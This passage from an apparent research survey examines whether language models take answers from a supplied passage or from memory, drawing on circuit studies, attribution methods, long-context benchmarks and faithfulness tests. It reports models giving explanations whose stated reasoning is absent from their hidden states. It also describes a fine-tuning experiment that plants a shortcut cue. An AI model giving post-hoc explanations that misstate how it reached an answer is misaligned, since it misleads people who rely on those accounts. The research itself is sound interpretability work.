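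To separate answers taken from the passage from answers recalled from memory, the researchers took 1,000 factual questions, had Llama-3-70B write a passage for each, and edited the answer in the passage. In a passage about the Space Needle, for example, they changed "Seattle" to "New York", so a model that answered "New York" must have taken it from the passage. For the memory circuit, they replaced "Seattle" with something that could not be an answer, such as a dash, so a model that still answered "Seattle" must have remembered it.

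They then tested the network's components, mainly its attention heads, which carry information from one word position to another, and its MLPs, which process the information at each position separately. For each component, the procedure was as follows:

1. Run the model on the question and the edited passage, and note the answer, such as "New York".
2. Run it on a corrupted version with an unrelated subject and answer, such as a passage about Big Sur in California.
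3. Repeat the first run, but give one component the output it had in the second run. Keep every other component's output as it was in the first run, so that any change in the answer comes directly from this component.
4. Measure how improbable the original answer has become.

The score of a component *g* is the average over all N examples:

score(g) = (1/N) Σᵢ [1 − P(aᵢ | output of g replaced)]

where aᵢ is the model's original answer to example *i*. If replacing one head's output lowers the probability of "New York" to 0.1, that example contributes 0.9. Basu and colleagues then replaced the highest-scoring components together, adding more until the score passed a threshold.

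When the answer came from the passage, replacing about 10 of Llama-3-8B's 1,024 attention heads was enough for a score above 0.95. When the answer came from memory, it took more than 30 heads to reach a fairly high score, and the MLPs mattered more. Disabling the passage circuit lowered accuracy more than disabling a random set of components did on Natural Questions, HotpotQA and NQ-Swap, a dataset that replaces the answers in passages with other names.

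In the lists Basu and colleagues published for Llama-3-8B, six of the 14 heads in the passage circuit are also among the 83 in the memory circuit. Chance would produce about one, so the two circuits overlap a fair amount, although Basu and colleagues describe the overlap as low.

The memory examples are also unusual because the passage contains no usable answer. A model might work differently when it ignores a readable answer in the passage because it remembers another one.

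The researchers could also make a model switch from memory to the passage. They multiplied the strongest attention to the passage by 10 in the circuit's three most important layers, and the model then took its answer from the passage on 92% of the memory questions. In these examples the passage "answer" is something like a dash, so the experiment shows that the source of an answer can be controlled but does not measure accuracy.

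### One attention head as an attribution

A few heads in the passage circuit attend mostly to the answer's position in the passage. Basu and colleagues turned one of them into an attribution method, AttnAttrib. Each time the model writes a word of the answer, AttnAttrib finds the passage sentence that receives the head's highest attention weight. It then ranks these sentences and returns the top ones. The model already computes these weights when it writes the answer, so the method needs no further runs, whereas occlusion needs one run for every masked word.

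They compared AttnAttrib with four alternatives:

- prompting the model to quote the evidence for its answer;
- letting it answer first and asking for the evidence in a second step;
- choosing the sentence most similar to the answer, as judged by a separate network;
- using the plain gradient.

AttnAttrib found the annotated source more often than these methods on Natural Questions, NQ-Swap and HotpotQA questions that need only one fact. On HotpotQA, its F1 was about 20% higher. Basu and colleagues did not compare it with occlusion or integrated gradients.

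The method works less well when the evidence is in several places. Llama-3-8B's F1 was 0.59 on HotpotQA questions that need one step, 0.51 on those that need two, and 0.43 on those that need five. Vicuna-7B's scores on the same three groups were 0.57, 0.47 and 0.36. Basu and colleagues chose the head using questions with a single fact, and they recommend repeating the search with multi-step questions.

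Even for one fact, the head identifies where the answer is but not why the model chose it. In the Scholastic passage, it would presumably point to the sentence with "September 1876" whether the model had used the meaning of "began" or just picked out a date. Ramnath and colleagues' rationales for BERT had a similar problem, because much of their agreement with people came from the answer words.

A more serious limitation is that the head also concentrates on the answer's position in the passage when the model answers from memory. Strong attribution to the passage therefore does not prove that the model took its answer from the passage.

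Basu and colleagues put this behaviour to use by adding the sentence AttnAttrib selected to the prompt as a hint and having the model answer again. Accuracy on the three datasets rose by up to 9% for Vicuna-7B and Llama-3-8B.

### Evidence that shares no words with the question

A generative model that takes its answer from the text may still find the right sentence through shared words. Many tests of long texts make this easy by hiding one sentence in a long document and asking about it in similar words. *NOLIMA* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test that removes this help. In one example, the hidden sentence says that a character called Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question is which character has been to Dresden. The two share almost no words, so the model has to use the stored fact that the opera house is in Dresden.

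The test therefore requires both sources of knowledge. It targets word overlap, and a model that uses its memory to connect the question to the evidence is doing what a competent reader would do.

Modarressi and colleagues tested 13 models on texts of up to 32,000 tokens, or word pieces. At 32,000 tokens, 11 of them scored less than half what they scored on short texts. GPT-4o, one of the two exceptions, fell from 99.3% to 69.7%. These models are now old, and the result may not hold for their successors.

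In newer results, the accuracy of two small models depends heavily on the kind of question. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports their accuracy on NoLiMa and on QA-1, a task from another long-text benchmark that hides the passage for a SQuAD question among other passages.

| Model and task | 4,000 tokens | 8,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
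| Qwen2.5-7B, NoLiMa | 36.7 | 32.9 | 27.2 | 17.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, QA-1 | 86.4 | 82.4 | 80.8 | 77.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, NoLiMa | 30.6 | 19.4 | 10.3 | 4.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, QA-1 | 85.2 | 80.0 | 77.0 | 75.4 |

The low NoLiMa scores at 4,000 tokens may partly reflect missing knowledge, since a small model might not have learned where the Semper Opera House is. The drop in scores as the text gets longer is better evidence, because the required knowledge stays the same. Between 4,000 and 32,000 tokens, Qwen2.5-7B lost 53% of its score on NoLiMa and 11% on QA-1. Word overlap probably accounts for much of this difference, although NoLiMa also requires an extra inference.

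The same paper's method adjusts how the model encodes word positions based on the question. It raised Qwen2.5-7B's NoLiMa score at 4,000 tokens from 36.7% to 56.5%. Adjusting positions shouldn't give a model new facts about Dresden, so many of the original failures probably happened because the model didn't find the relevant sentence.

Distractors make the evidence even harder to find. *UNREAL* (2026) added other excerpts to a text that still contained the evidence. Excerpts that a search had selected as relevant to the question lowered the NoLiMa score more than the same number of random ones. This resembles what Jia and Liang found with BiDAF, but these distractors were ordinary excerpts, not text written to mislead a model.

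### Facts that contradict stored knowledge

Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, extended NoLiMa to test whether models follow the text when it conflicts with what they have learned. They gave the models texts of 10,000 to 1 million characters and told them to answer only from the text and list the lines they based the answer on.

In the basic version, one line says that Stuart has been vegan for years, and the question is which character cannot eat Brandade. To answer, a model must have learned that Brandade contains fish. In a second version, another line supplies this fact by saying that Brandade is a dish of salted cod. In the contradictory version, the second line is false, stating for example that falafel contains minced lamb or that black coffee is brewed in whole milk. A model that relies on what it learned in training would conclude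 that a vegan can eat falafel.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash still gave mostly correct answers when the text contradicted their stored knowledge, although they cited the right lines less often. GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and two versions of Claude Sonnet declined more sharply. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, fell only from 79% to 72% correct. GPT-OSS-120B fell from 28% to 8%, but it had already failed most questions when the second line was true.

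So some current models can answer from a passage even when it contradicts what they learned in training, at least when instructed to. The test doesn't show what they would do without that instruction.

It also allows a shortcut. A question about who cannot eat falafel suggests that somebody has a dietary restriction, and the false line about falafel names no one. A model could look for a person with a restriction, find Stuart and answer correctly without using the false line. Trivedi and colleagues would call this disconnected reasoning. Banerjee and colleagues count the cited lines partly to catch such cases.

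The table shows how often each model cited the two lines it needed, in percent, when the second line was true.

| Model | Line about the person | Line about the food or drink |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.5 | 99.8 |
| GPT-5 | 95.1 | 98.6 |
| GLM-5.2 | 78.5 | 85.2 |
| GPT-4o | 71.3 | 20.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67.4 | 80.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64.6 | 21.4 |
| o3-mini | 54.9 | 88.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 26.1 | 29.4 |
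| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 11.8 | 6.5 |

The question shares the word "Brandade" with the line about the food but no distinctive word with the line about Stuart. o3-mini cited the food line far more often, as we would expect if it searched mainly by shared words. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash found both kinds of line almost every time, so they show little of the weakness that NoLiMa revealed in older models.

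GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 show the opposite pattern. Banerjee and colleagues treat the models' missing citations as incomplete evidence, but both models have probably learned what is in a cappuccino. If they answered from that knowledge without using the line, leaving it out accurately reflected where the answer came from. The true version of the test can't distinguish this from careless citing.

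The contradictory version should show whether a model uses the passage, because the model's memory cannot supply the false fact. Banerjee and colleagues report that the gap between correct answers and correct answers with correct citations generally widened on this version. They take this as a sign that models reach the expected answer without using the text that justifies it. But the gap narrowed for the three models with public weights, from 6 points to 2 for GLM-5.2, from 20 to 3 for GPT-OSS-120B and from 6 to 1 for Nemotron, though the last two had few correct answers left.

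### Correct answers without the complete evidence

Banerjee and colleagues also tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash on 50 questions about news articles from the MultiHop-RAG dataset. Each question requires two to four facts from different articles. In one condition, the models read all the articles that contained the evidence, plus 20 others. In another, a search program gave them the excerpts that most resembled the question, as many commercial systems do.

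When the search returned ten excerpts per question, it found every annotated fact for only 28% of the 50 questions. Yet GPT-5 answered 60% correctly, so it got at least 16 questions right without all the annotated facts. With four excerpts, the search found every fact for 14% of the questions and GPT-5 answered 58% correctly, so it got at least 22 right without all the facts.

These answers have several possible explanations. The dataset has been public since 2024, so GPT-5 may have seen some of the articles in training. It may also have guessed, particularly on the 21 questions that ask for a comparison. Some questions may not need every annotated fact, as Min and colleagues found for most of the HotpotQA questions they examined.

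When the models had all the articles, GPT-5 answered 86% of the questions correctly, Claude Sonnet 4.5 82% and Gemini 3 Flash 78%. Only 28%, 8% and 28% of the answers, respectively, were correct and cited every annotated line. But news articles tend to repeat one another, and a model that cited a different sentence with the same fact would get no credit, so the gap between these scores is too crude to measure how often answers were unfaithful.

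Asking a model for citations can change its answers. On the same 50 questions, adding the request for line numbers raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score from 68% to 82% and GPT-5's from 82% to 86%, while Gemini 3 Flash's fell from 80% to 78%. The largest of these changes is only seven questions. On the long NoLiMa texts, the Sonnet and Gemini models gained 9 to 19 points, but the two prompts also differed in other ways. For example, only the citation prompt let the model reply that the text contains no answer.

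In a different test, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 answered questions that were each about one of 11 research papers. The models received either all 11 papers together or three retrieved paragraphs, and another language model graded their answers from 0 to 1. On the 38 answerable questions, Opus 4.6 averaged 0.697 with the full papers and at best 0.566 with three paragraphs, while GPT-5.5 averaged 0.671 and 0.539. Their answers must therefore have depended partly on the text, since removing text would not have lowered the scores of answers given purely from memory.

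### A model's own account of its evidence

Unlike BERT, a generative model can also explain its answer when asked. *NeuroFaith* (Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues, 2026) checks such explanations by comparing them with the network's hidden states. Its questions come without a passage, so the results concern reasoning from memory, but they are relevant to any explanation a model writes after answering.

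Each question requires two steps. To name the home country of the director of *Persona*, a model should first identify Ingmar Bergman and then recall that he was Swedish. The researchers asked the model the question and then asked it to explain its answer. Another language model extracted the intermediate fact from the explanation. The researchers looked for the same fact in the first model's hidden states at the last word piece of "Persona", across a range of early to middle layers. They used Patchscopes, a method that inserts a hidden state into a new prompt and has the model describe it in words.

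Bhan and colleagues call an explanation faithful if the fact it mentions appears in at least one of those states. The table groups each model's correct answers, as percentages, by what the explanation said and what the researchers found in the network.

| Explanation and hidden states | Gemma-2 2B | Gemma-2 9B | Gemma-2 27B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right fact in both | 40.3 | 54.0 | 62.4 | 50.9 |
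| Right fact in the explanation only | 17.7 | 20.0 | 15.3 | 19.3 |
| Same wrong fact in both | 8.1 | 6.8 | 6.4 | 5.2 |
| Explanation wrong or missing the fact, right fact in the network | 6.1 | 4.2 | 3.1 | 4.0 |
| Explanation wrong or missing the fact, right fact not found | 27.8 | 14.9 | 12.8 | 20.6 |

Between 22% and 42% of the correct answers came with a wrong or missing intermediate fact (the sum of the last three rows). Bhan and colleagues interpret the last row as shortcut learning, in which the model has connected *Persona* directly with Sweden. That would be equivalent to answering a HotpotQA question without its first step.

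The second row matters more for anyone who relies on explanations. In 15% to 20% of the correct answers, the explanation named the right fact, but the researchers found no trace of that fact in the hidden states. The model may have worked out a justification only when asked for one, as seems to have happened with the unfaithful citations that Wallat and colleagues measured. Readers cannot tell these explanations from the faithful ones, because both name the right fact.

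Patchscopes examined the hidden states at one position and seven layers in the Gemma models, so it could have missed a fact stored elsewhere. As with the probes on BERT, finding a fact also doesn't prove that the model used it. In Gemma-2 2B, Patchscopes found the right intermediate fact for 48.3% of the correct answers and 47.4% of the wrong ones, so its presence was almost unrelated to whether the model answered correctly. The difference was larger in Gemma-2 27B, where it found the fact for 64.9% of the correct answers and 46.9% of the wrong ones.

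All four models are small or old by current standards and answered at most 22.3% of the questions correctly. Among the Gemma models, the larger ones gave a higher share of explanations with the right fact in both places, but only testing could show whether this trend continues in today's much larger systems.

For questions that do come with a passage, Basu and colleagues found that prompting Vicuna and the smaller Llama-3 to quote their own evidence located the sentence annotated as the answer's source less reliably than the single attention head did.

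### Cues learned in fine-tuning

Some models carry out their intermediate steps in vectors that are never turned into text, which leaves no written reasoning to check. In *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) studied one such method, COCONUT, which gradually replaces written reasoning steps with vectors during fine-tuning.

Researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on HotpotQA and planted a shortcut. They had GPT-4o write a long text related to each correct answer without stating it, and put this text before the question. In their example, a sentence about Trump visiting China comes before a question about who is president of the United States. A model can then do well by answering with whatever the added text is about.

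After this training, the model's accuracy was close to 100% when the added text concerned the right answer, nearly zero when it concerned a wrong answer, and 13% when there was no added text. A model trained without the added texts scored slightly above 60% in all three cases. Llama 3 therefore showed no tendency to use this cue until training rewarded doing so.

Zhang and colleagues blame the hidden reasoning steps. After the first round of training, when the model still wrote out its reasoning, about 20% of its errors on the misleading texts followed the cue. From the second round on, when vectors were introduced, nearly 100% did. But by then the model had seen every planted cue twice, and the researchers did not train a comparison model that kept its written reasoning throughout, so more practice with the cue might have had the same effect. BERT, which writes no reasoning, became similarly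 dependent on answer position after Ko and colleagues' skewed training.
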